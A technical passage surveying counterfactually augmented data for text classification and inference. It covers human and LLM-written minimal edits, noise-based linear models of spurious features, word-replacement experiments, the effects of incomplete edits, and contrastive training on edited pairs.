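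Difficulty alone does not explain the model's lower accuracy on the edited examples. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, and on three other datasets people scored 1.2 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples. The model misclassified 6.2% of the original film reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These rates add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs in which it got at least one version wrong, so it was hardly ever wrong about both. When it failed on a pair, it had usually given both versions the same label.

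Most edits took one to three minutes each, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Sentences for grammatical analysis took longer, about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by checking which ones a model gets wrong, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

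### What has changed with current models

All the classifiers above are small and old by today's standards. In recent work, large language models usually write the edits, but researchers often still train small classifiers on them. The prompt in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) closely resembles the instructions on Mechanical Turk: change the premise as little as possible so that a given label applies, and keep the hypothesis unchanged. *SALAD* (2025) uses simple prompts of this kind for sentiment, sexism and inference, and *Truth or Twist?* (2025) trains BERT on 500 examples and their machine-written edits.

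Machine-written edits are much cheaper, which removes the main objection of Huang and colleagues, but they are less reliable. An early comparison on harmful language, *People Make Better Edits* (2023), found that human edits worked better. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write edits in six languages, then added the edits to the training data of a multilingual BERT. Accuracy on inference rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English but fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili. These results are modest, given that adding the edits also gave the model more training data. The researchers blame edits that failed to change the true label. For English inference pairs, only 43–51% of the edits changed even a classifier's prediction. Some models returned the text unchanged, and others just inserted "not", a habit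 that may also have caused trouble with human edits. *iFlip* (2026) also describes inference pairs as especially hard to edit, because of the logical relation between the two sentences.

Checking the edits helps. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) worked on identifying a review's opinion of each part of a product, such as praise for a laptop's battery and criticism of its screen. They kept an edit only if it reversed the opinion of one part, preserved the opinions of the others and passed checks for fluency and contradiction.

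| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary reviews (%) | Score on edited pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With opposite words swapped in | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With unchecked edits from a prompted model | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| With checked edits | 88.4 | 74.6 |

The improvement was again much larger on edited text than on ordinary text, and the comparison did not hold the amount of training data fixed.

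Human edits also need checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) re-examined restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to try to change the opinion of the food or the service. It used 89 edits that had failed according to a majority of other workers. Two language models acting as judges rejected 84% of these, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct by the human labels. Such models could now do much of the reading that took Kaushik and colleagues four weeks.

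Small edits still expose weaknesses in large language models when used as tests. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) finds that the models cope better with long-winded prompts than with short changes that alter the meaning, and recommends testing them with changes to a quantifier or a unit. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), successive edits to logic problems barely affected most models' overall accuracy. But on a difficult set of law-school admission questions, individual answers changed from one version to the next, even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that reasons before answering.

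## Noise in causal and spurious features as an explanation

Almost every film review contains words that express its verdict, so a classifier could ignore the film's genre. Kaushik and colleagues' follow-up study suggests that classifiers still use words such as "horror" because they detect the verdict imperfectly, and the genre supplies some of the information they miss. The study develops this idea in two linear models with normally distributed variables, one for each direction of causation, and then tests it by replacing words in training texts with random ones.

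### When the text causes the label

In the causal model, someone reads the review and then rates it. Let $x_1$ be the amount of praise in the review, $x_2$ the amount of discussion of romance, and $y$ the rating. A hidden variable $z$, such as the film's budget, affects both the praise and the romance:

$$\begin{aligned} x_1 &= bz + u_1 && \text{(praise)}\\ x_2 &= cz + u_2 && \text{(romance)}\\ y &= a x_1 + u_y && \text{(rating)} \end{aligned}$$

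With unlimited data, plain regression gives the weights $(a, 0)$, because holding the praise fixed blocks the only path between romance and the rating, $x_2 \leftarrow z \rightarrow x_1 \rightarrow y$.

Now suppose the regression has only a noisy measurement of the praise, with noise of variance $s$. Holding the measurement fixed does not hold the praise itself fixed, so the path stays partly open. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $C$ is their covariance, the weights become

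$$\beta_1 = \frac{a(V_1V_2 - C^2)}{V_1V_2 - C^2 + sV_2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{a\,s\,C}{V_1V_2 - C^2 + sV_2}$$

For example, if every coefficient and every variance in the equations is 1, then $V_1 = V_2 = 2$ and $C = 1$:

| Variance of the noise on praise | Weight on praise | Weight on romance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.50 |

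Romance has no effect on the rating, but it gives information about the budget, and so about praise that the measurement missed.

Adding noise to romance ($x_2$) changes nothing when praise is measured exactly, because romance already has a weight of zero. When both measurements are noisy, extra noise on romance moves weight back to praise. In the second row of the table, adding noise of variance 10 to romance changes the weights from (0.60, 0.20) to (0.66, 0.03).

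### When the label causes the text

In the anticausal model, the reviewer's verdict $y$ is one of several hidden traits that shape the review. Another trait, $q$, might be the kind of film. Each trait produces its own words:

$$\begin{aligned} y &= bz + u_y, & q &= az + u_q\\ x_1 &= dy + u_1, & x_2 &= cq + u_2 \end{aligned}$$

The spurious weight is now non-zero even without measurement error. Two reviewers with the same verdict may praise a film to different degrees, so the praise reveals the verdict only approximately. Let $v_1$ be the variance of all the noise in $x_1$, including any measurement error. If $V_y$ is the variance of the verdict and $K$ is its covariance with $x_2$, the weight on $x_2$ is

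$$\beta_2 = \frac{K v_1}{(d^2V_y + v_1)V_2 - d^2K^2}$$

As long as the verdict and the romance are correlated, the spurious weight is zero only when $v_1 = 0$, meaning the wording reveals the verdict exactly. More noise in $x_1$ increases the spurious weight, as in the causal model, and more noise in $x_2$ decreases it.

### How editing removes the spurious weight

An editor who reverses a review's verdict changes $x_1$ and $y$ but leaves $x_2$ unchanged. This resembles an intervention on $x_1$ in the causal model and an intervention on $y$ in the anticausal model, where the editor simulates the review that the opposite verdict would have produced.

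If each edit reverses the signs of $x_1$ and $y$, every original $(x_1, x_2, y)$ has a partner $(-x_1, x_2, -y)$. The products $x_1x_2$ and $x_2y$ have opposite signs in the two versions, so each averages to zero over the pair. This makes $C$ and $K$ zero in the combined data. The formulas then give a spurious weight of zero however noisy $x_1$ is, because the edits remove the correlation that made the noise harmful.

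This calculation assumes that the editor changes everything $x_1$ represents. Joshi and He use a similar anticausal model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) to study when such editing is effective.

The causal model is difficult to apply to text because a computer reads a review without measurement error. Kaushik and colleagues reply that a network trained on a limited number of reviews learns imperfect representations, which have a similar effect. For example, a network may detect criticism in "awful" but not in "I checked my watch twice", so its internal measure of the reviewer's verdict omits a complaint that is in the text. This is an analogy, and they acknowledge that a gap remains between linear models and real text.

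### A worked regression

The anticausal case is easy to calculate with numbers. Let $y$ have variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = y + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad x_2 = y + \text{noise of variance } 0.25$$

The regression depends only on variances and covariances, so we can write $x_2$ this way even though its connection with $y$ runs through $z$. The spurious feature is more accurate than the causal feature in training. Each feature's weight is the reciprocal of its noise variance, divided by 1 plus the sum of both reciprocals. The reciprocals are 1 for the causal feature and 4 for the spurious feature, so their weights are 1/6 and 4/6.

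Suppose the correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ reverses in a new setting. The table shows the average squared error on clean test data after different kinds of training. Always predicting the mean of $y$ would give an error of 1.

| Change to the training data | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Error in the same setting | Error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
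| Noise of variance 10 on $x_2$ | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Noise of variance 10 on $x_1$ | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 3.28 |
| Edited partner for every example | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Noise on the causal feature barely changes the error in the familiar setting, because $x_2$ predicts well enough there, but it makes the error after the reversal much larger. Noise on the spurious feature nearly triples the error in the familiar setting but removes most of the increase in error caused by the reversal.

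The benefit depends on how much the correlation changes. Suppose in the new setting $x_2 = ky$ plus the same amount of noise as before. Then $k = 1$ means no change and $k = -1$ means a complete reversal. Adding noise to $x_2$ in training reduces the error only if $k$ is below about 0.37. At $k = 0.5$, the added noise makes predictions worse.

### Replacing words with random ones

The models predict that adding noise to the causal words in real text should make a classifier rely more on other words and do worse out of distribution. Adding noise to the other words should lower accuracy in distribution but help, at least comparatively, out of distribution.

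Kaushik and colleagues treated the words that editors had changed in the 1,707 training reviews as causal and all other words as non-causal. They replaced between 10% and 100% of one group with random words from the vocabulary, trained classifiers on the result, and repeated each experiment five times. They also tried choosing the causal words automatically, using either attention, which is the weight that a recurrent network gives each word, or saliency, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in a word.

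| Training words replaced (accuracy, %) | Linear, film reviews | Linear, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| All edited words | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| All unedited words | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| All words chosen by attention | 83.6 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 68.9 |
| All words not chosen by attention | 77.3 | 74.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
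| All words chosen by saliency | 77.5 | 72.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| All words not chosen by saliency | 79.1 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Replacing the edited words reduced both classifiers to near chance on Yelp, although they still did fairly well on film reviews. When the unedited words were replaced instead, the linear classifier gained 1.5 points on Yelp, 3.7 on Amazon and 3.9 on Twitter, as the theory predicts. BERT, however, lost 13.6 points on Yelp, 14.4 on Amazon and 17.7 on Twitter, compared with 16.1 on film reviews.

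For BERT, only a relative prediction held. Replacing unedited words hurt accuracy less than replacing edited ones on all three sources, but did not improve it. Replacing only 10% of the unedited words seemed to help, raising BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 85.4%. But replacing 10% of the words chosen by attention also raised its accuracy on film reviews from 87.4% to 93.0%, which the theory doesn't predict. Either a little noise helps BERT whichever words are replaced, or the accuracies measured without noise are too low for a fair comparison.

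BERT's losses have several possible causes. Some genre words may also predict the verdict on other sites, like an $x_2$ with a high value of $k$. Besides adding noise to $x_2$, the random words include some verdict words, such as "excellent", and they all break up the sentences that BERT uses to interpret the surrounding words. A linear classifier ignores word order, so broken sentences hurt it less. But word order can't be the whole explanation, because a recurrent network also reads words in order, and its accuracy on Yelp rose from 71.2% to 75.4%.

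The words chosen by attention and saliency did not behave like the edited words. Replacing the words that these methods had *not* chosen lowered BERT's score on Yelp much more than replacing the chosen ones. BERT's score of 68.9 after replacing every word chosen by attention looks like an outlier, since it scored 85.4 with 90% of them replaced. The contrast with the edited words is weaker for the linear classifier, where the words chosen by saliency followed the same pattern on Yelp, with smaller differences. The comparison also doesn't equalise the number of words replaced, so a method that chooses few words will seem to have chosen unimportant ones.

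### Highlighted reviews and inference pairs

The researchers repeated the test on longer film reviews in which people had highlighted the evidence for the verdict without editing it. They used Longformer, a relative of BERT that handles longer texts. Replacing all the highlighted words with random ones lowered its accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 62.2%, while replacing all the other words lowered it only to 84.7%. The paper's text gives the second change as a gain of 3.9 points, but its table shows a loss of that size. Accuracy rose slightly at intermediate levels of replacement, to 89.9% when 60% of the other words were random.

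The linear classifier gave a less clear result on these reviews. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 16.9 points when random words replaced the highlighted words and by 14.6 points when they replaced the other words. Replacing the other words also reduced its accuracy on the film reviews themselves to 50%.

For natural language inference, many pairs of sentences have only one or two marked words, which leaves little to replace. Kaushik and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. No neutral pair had that many, so the task became a choice between entailment and contradiction. This left 6,318 pairs, according to *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021).

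The selection also made the comparison uneven. Many of these pairs had far more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing all the marked words destroyed more of the text. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the test on pairs in which the two groups differed in size by at most 30%. The table shows how many points BERT lost when all the words in one group were random.

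| Test pairs (loss in points) | Marked words, all selected pairs | Unmarked words, all selected pairs | Marked words, similar numbers | Unmarked words, similar numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 19.7 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Edited premises | 21.3 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Edited hypotheses | 31.5 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 22.3 | 4.8 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 25.4 | 5.1 | 21.7 | 15.0 |

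Marked words still mattered more, but on MNLI the difference shrank from 17–21 points to about 7, so much of the original difference came from the number of words replaced. Noise in the marked words also no longer lowered accuracy more on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones, except on the last test set. That comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy on edited premises started at only 66.9% and could not fall much further before reaching chance. Replacing all the unmarked words lowered accuracy on every set of unfamiliar pairs in both versions, although replacing only 10% of them raised it by about a point on edited premises.

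In the film reviews, by contrast, most words were unedited. Replacing all the unedited words changed far more text than replacing all the edited ones, but did less harm on Yelp. The unequal numbers of edited and unedited words therefore can't explain the result for sentiment.

### Testing the mechanism or locating the causal words

The noise account claims that edited words carry the stable signal about the verdict, and that classifiers use spurious words because that signal is poorly measured. A fall in accuracy after destroying the edited words supports the first claim, but it would occur under almost any explanation of why classifiers learn shortcuts.

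The revised film reviews test the second claim more closely because they resemble the worked regression after the reversal, keeping the unedited words but reversing the verdict. When half of the edited words in the training data were random, the linear classifier lost only 3.3 points of accuracy on original reviews but 18.3 on revised ones. The regression shows the same pattern when $x_1$ is noisy. Replacing all the unedited words raised the linear classifier's accuracy on revised reviews from 51.8% to 74.3%, also as predicted.

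When every edited word was random, BERT scored 69.0% on original reviews and 31.8% on their revised versions. These figures add up to about 100%, as expected from a classifier that gives both versions the same answer. BERT had apparently learned to judge reviews only by their unedited words.

These results show that adding noise shifts a classifier towards spurious words, but not that noise was why it used them in the first place. A direct test would improve a classifier's measurement of the verdict without changing the correlations in the training data, then check whether its reliance on genre falls. BERT's accuracy of 82.2% on revised reviews, against 51.8% for the linear classifier, fits the noise explanation. But BERT's earlier training on other text may also have reduced its reliance on genre, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better measurement.

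### Shortcuts without noise

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the causal feature has no noise at all. In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the input is

$$x = [\,10z,\; y,\; \text{298 noise features}\,]$$

The second number is the label itself, so a rule that used only this number would always be correct. The shortcut $z$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

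The cause is the size of the features. Cross-entropy training tends towards the rule that separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the label feature, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the label feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, which the classifier can memorise by putting small weights on the noise features, but this doesn't help on new examples. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong, or 36% overall. Puli and colleagues prove that the classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the causal feature when the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut and the number of noise features are large enough.

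This doesn't contradict the derivations of Kaushik and colleagues, which use squared error. Least squares on the same 1,000 examples would put a weight of 1 on the label feature and 0 on everything else, because that fits the data perfectly. But most text classifiers train with cross-entropy, so noise isn't necessary for shortcuts in practice. Puli and colleagues also use a different remedy. They change the loss to discourage very confident answers, which reduces reliance on shortcuts without edits or knowledge of the shortcut.

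Replacing words with random ones cannot distinguish between these explanations, because under both, making the shortcut unreliable in training should push a classifier towards the causal feature.

### Later tests

Kaushik and colleagues proposed the word-replacement test as a speculative way to check whether a method has found the causal words. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to words chosen automatically from inference pairs because a trained classifier's output was most sensitive to them. The words passed the test, since hiding them in the training data lowered BERT's accuracy more than hiding the others did, on both familiar and unfamiliar test sets. But they matched people's choices only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.46. The classifier had also been trained on the original data, so it could have been sensitive to shortcuts.

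The worked regression shows how a spurious feature could pass the test. On data where the spurious feature $x_2$ is still correlated with the label, adding noise to $x_2$ raises the error to 0.46, while adding noise to $x_1$ raises it only to 0.19, so $x_2$ looks like the important feature. The test can expose a spurious feature only on data where its correlation with the label has weakened or reversed.

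A milder version of the test changes fewer words and uses plausible substitutes. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on 50 film reviews in which people had marked the evidence. They made seven copies of each review and used a language model to replace 5% of the unmarked words. As a control, they replaced 5% of all words.

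| Training reviews (accuracy, %) | Film reviews | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 originals | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| With copies, any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| With copies, unmarked words replaced | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |

SST-2 is another collection of film-review sentences. Sparing the marked words gave better results on every test set, but only by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and the results of the ten runs overlapped. The two treatments were also nearly the same, because people marked about six short phrases in each review and a random 5% replacement would seldom have touched them.

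Removing the unmarked words avoids the problem of random words. Katakkar and colleagues tested one method that trains a model to extract the marked words and then classifies the review from those words alone. BERT's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 91.6% on Yelp and from 78.1% to 92.3% on Amazon, though it fell by 2 points on Twitter. These gains suggest that BERT's losses in the earlier experiment came partly from the random words.

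The same method made inference worse on most test sets. Katakkar and colleagues point out that people had marked 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews and 80% in the inference pairs. "Amazing" is praise in almost any review, but a word that supports entailment in one pair may support contradiction in another. The label depends on the relation between the two sentences, so no fixed set of words serves as $x_1$.

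Relying on words that people marked as important does not guarantee better sentiment classification either. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) trained classifiers on SST-2 to give these words more importance. None of its in-domain measures, including agreement with the human choices, correlated with accuracy on out-of-domain reviews.

Non-causal features can also remain useful in a new setting. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The model did better with all the recorded variables than with only the direct causes, and the paper suggests that the other variables contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. The noise account predicts this result when the causal features are measured imperfectly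 and the correlations mostly hold in the new setting.

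## Edits that change only some of the causal features

An edited partner removes a spurious correlation without other losses only if the editor changes every feature that determines the label, and editors often change fewer. Joshi and He give an example from natural language inference in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, so it entails "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor makes this hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false, but in the edited pair "two" appears once with each label, just as an irrelevant word would. A classifier trained on many such pairs can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number.

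### A linear model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He analyse this in an anticausal linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it produces a list of causal features $x_r$ and a list of spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

Every feature has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The squared lengths of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ measure how strongly the corresponding features signal the label, and both equal 1.

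A complete edit moves the causal features by $-2y\mu_r$, to where they would be under the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Least squares then gives the spurious features no weight, as in the models of Kaushik and colleagues, and recovers the robust model, which uses only $x_r$.

Suppose that editors change one part of the causal features, $x_e$, but not the rest, $x_u$. Let $a$ be the squared length of the edited part of $\mu_r$, so the untouched part has squared length $1-a$. The untouched features stay the same when the label flips, just as spurious features do, so the regression gives them zero weight too.

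A regression that uses features with total signal $S$ has squared error $1/(1+S)$. This is $1/2$ for the robust model and $1/(1+a)$ after incomplete edits, whatever happens to the spurious features. Plain training gives the features weights $\mu/3$, where $\mu$ combines $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$. If the spurious features carry no information about the label in the new setting, the resulting model predicts $(y + e_1 + e_2)/3$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 1. Its squared error is $4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3$.

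Joshi and He measure how far each model's predictions are from the robust model's, which in this setting equals the extra squared error:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plain training:}\quad & \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}\\
\text{incomplete edits:}\quad & \frac{1}{1+a} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}
\end{aligned}$$

Augmentation does harm when the second quantity is larger, which happens when $a < 1/2$.

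The paper gives a threshold of about 0.767 instead, because its appendix gives the error after incomplete edits as $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$. The difference arises because the proof sets the average product of the edited and untouched features, $E[x_u x_e^\top]$, to zero. These features are independent among examples with the same label, but both depend on the label, so the correct value is $\mu_u\mu_e^\top$. The proof includes this term when it calculates $E[x_r x_r^\top]$ but omits it here. Restoring it changes the last term of the formula from $a$ to $2a/(1+a)$, which lowers the threshold to 1/2.

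| Edited share of the signal, $a$ | Extra error, corrected | Extra error, as printed | Extra error without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Both formulas imply that augmentation hurts at $a = 0.25$ and helps at $a = 0.8$. They disagree only between 0.5 and 0.767.

The threshold also depends on what happens to the spurious correlation. The next table gives the total squared error in predicting the label. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

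| Spurious correlation in the new setting | Plain training | Edits with $a = 0.25$ | Edits with $a = 0.8$ | Complete edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gone | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

If the correlation reverses, even very incomplete edits are better than none. If it persists, even complete edits are worse than none.

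This may help explain why human edits improved sentiment classifiers more than inference models. An editor who reverses the verdict of a film review has to change nearly every expression of it, or the review will contradict itself, so $a$ is probably high. In inference, an editor can often make a hypothesis false by changing one word, leaving unchanged every other word that could have made it false.

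### Training on one kind of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human-edited inference pairs into six types:

- changing a negation, as in adding "not";
- changing a quantity, as in "many children" to "three children";
- replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, as in "swimming" to "running";
- inserting words;
- deleting words;
- replacing a short phrase, as in "saw" to "had just met".

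They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type separately. The baseline was trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
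| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements gave worse results than training on ordinary pairs for all five other types of edit, and training on insertions gave worse results for four. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, which Joshi and He attribute to the category being broad, since replacing a phrase can include replacing a word.

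The harm was less consistent when they repeated the experiment with different random samples of the data. Models trained on word or phrase replacements now beat the baseline, on average, on all six types of edit. Only models trained on insertions did worse than the baseline on four other types, with the largest loss on negations (57.8% against 66.8%). The evidence that training on one kind of edit makes a model worse at others is therefore strong only for insertions.

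Unedited examples can also prevent the loss. When edits made up only 10% of a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, the model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on word replacements, compared with 79.9% for the baseline. The unedited examples presumably kept the other causal features useful.

Edits helped more on yes/no questions. The training set had 9,427 questions, including 683 from the edited collection. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit, raising it from 69.0% to 80.8% on phrase replacements. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on word and phrase replacements but raised it by 8 points on insertions.

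### More types, more data and stronger models

Joshi and He then tested inference models on MNLI, which draws on other kinds of text. They started with only insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and with all six it exceeded the accuracy from ordinary pairs. Because the amount of data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the variety of edits matters.

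Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. On MNLI, edited data were better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the benefit of edits levelled off, while ordinary data continued to help. For yes/no questions, when models were tested on another question collection, edits were about as good as ordinary data at around 1,000 examples, and adding more edits made the results worse. Joshi and He suspect the models were overfitting to a few types of edit. Further edits may change the same causal features again, whereas new ordinary examples can reveal new ones.

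The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the edited collection and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn varied causal features from ordinary pairs, so it gains less from the edits.

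A later experiment in *SALAD* supports the same conclusion. It tested a larger version of RoBERTa on MNLI pairs chosen to be hard to solve from the hypothesis alone. The model averaged 73.6% when trained on the originals and 71.6% when trained on the originals with human edits.

### Shortcuts that editing creates

Besides hiding causal features, edits can add spurious ones. Suppose 20 hypotheses in an inference dataset contain "not", 14 of them contradictions and 6 entailed. If editors add a copy of each, edited to flip its label but keep "not", the word appears equally often with each label. Suppose instead that they flip the 14 contradictions by deleting "not", flip the 6 entailed hypotheses as before, and turn copies of 30 other hypotheses into contradictions by inserting "not". Of the 56 hypotheses that now contain "not", 50 are contradictions, so the share has risen from 70% to 89%.

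Joshi and He found this pattern in the real data. Among hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", the share of contradictions was higher in the edited collection than in ordinary pairs. They tested models on pairs where negation was misleading. On the "and false is not true" test that Huang and colleagues used, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on the edited collection. On natural MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

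The edits also strengthened a link between entailment and shared words. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, the label was entailment more often in the edited collection than in ordinary pairs. Predicting entailment from shared words fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Models trained on either collection scored below 10% on a test of such cases, so it is unclear whether the edits made models rely on this shortcut more.

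*Competency Problems* (2021) analyses when edits remove correlations between individual features and labels. If editing changes each feature independently, there are three ways to get unbiased edited data: start with unbiased data, change every feature in every edit, or have the label flip in half of the edits containing each feature. For the word "not", the last option would require many edits that contain it but keep the original label. The paper adds that human edits can't realistically meet the independence assumption, and that large edited datasets probably contain such biases.

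Edits for detecting sexism had a similar side effect, because they often removed the mention of women along with the sexism. Sen and colleagues found that training on these edits raised BERT's false alarm rate from 32% to 49% on HateCheck's test sentences about women.

### More varied edits

Joshi and He suggest having a language model fill in different parts of each text, then asking people to label the results. Howard, Singer and colleagues later tried looser automatic edits of film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022). Their program kept words for the main concepts, such as "movie" and "plot devices", while a language model trained on text of the opposite sentiment rewrote the rest. Models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on human edits in most of their tests with unfamiliar text. However, looser rewrites make it less certain that the nuisance features stayed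 the same.

In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) increased the number of edits per inference pair from one to four, each made to a different sentence or for a different target label. Average accuracy on five out-of-distribution tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, compared with 61.2% for 20,000 ordinary pairs. Unlike Joshi and He, they let the training set grow with the number of edits, from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the variety of edits may explain only part of the gain.

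Using more languages may not add much variety to the edits. In the six-language study by Wang and colleagues, models tended to change similar words in English, German and Spanish.

Another approach is to choose edits that break a known shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts with phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is", which always accompanied a contradiction in SNLI. Its language model edits only the premises, so each phrase ends up equally common with both labels, and no edit can insert "not" into a hypothesis.

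After further training on these pairs, a small model called ELECTRA answered both versions of a pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, resampled on each pass through the data, limited the fall to 1 point without reducing the gain. The same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the result does not show that the model can handle other kinds of edits.

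### Training on pairs

Qiu and colleagues change the training method instead of the edits. They argue that cross-entropy encourages a model to ignore whatever an edit leaves alone. Suppose the changed words add $m$ to the model's score for the original and $-m$ to its score for the edit, while the unchanged words add $v$ to both. The loss for the pair is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(m+v)}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{-(m-v)}\right)$$

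This is lowest at $v = 0$. With $m = 2$, for example, it is 0.25 when $v = 0$ and 0.36 when $v = 1$.

Their method puts each original in the same training batch as its edits and adds a contrastive loss, which makes the representations of examples more similar if they share a label and less similar if they don't. Most comparisons are between unrelated texts, which differ in many words, so the words that editors left unchanged become useful again. The table shows the results for RoBERTa on inference.

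| Training method (accuracy, %) | MNLI | Negation test | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70.4 | 52.5 | 64.7 |
| Human edits | 70.4 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| Human edits, same batch | 70.8 | 54.4 | 66.0 |
| Human edits, contrastive loss | 71.2 | 51.4 | 65.3 |
| Human edits, both changes | 71.8 | 55.2 | 66.8 |

The edits again lowered the score on the negation test, but putting pairs in the same batch and adding the contrastive loss together more than reversed the drop. The gain on MNLI was only 1.4 points. BERT's average also rose, from 52.7% to 55.6%, but its score on the negation test stayed below the score from ordinary pairs. Putting pairs in the same batch without the contrastive loss did not always help, and it lowered T5's average.

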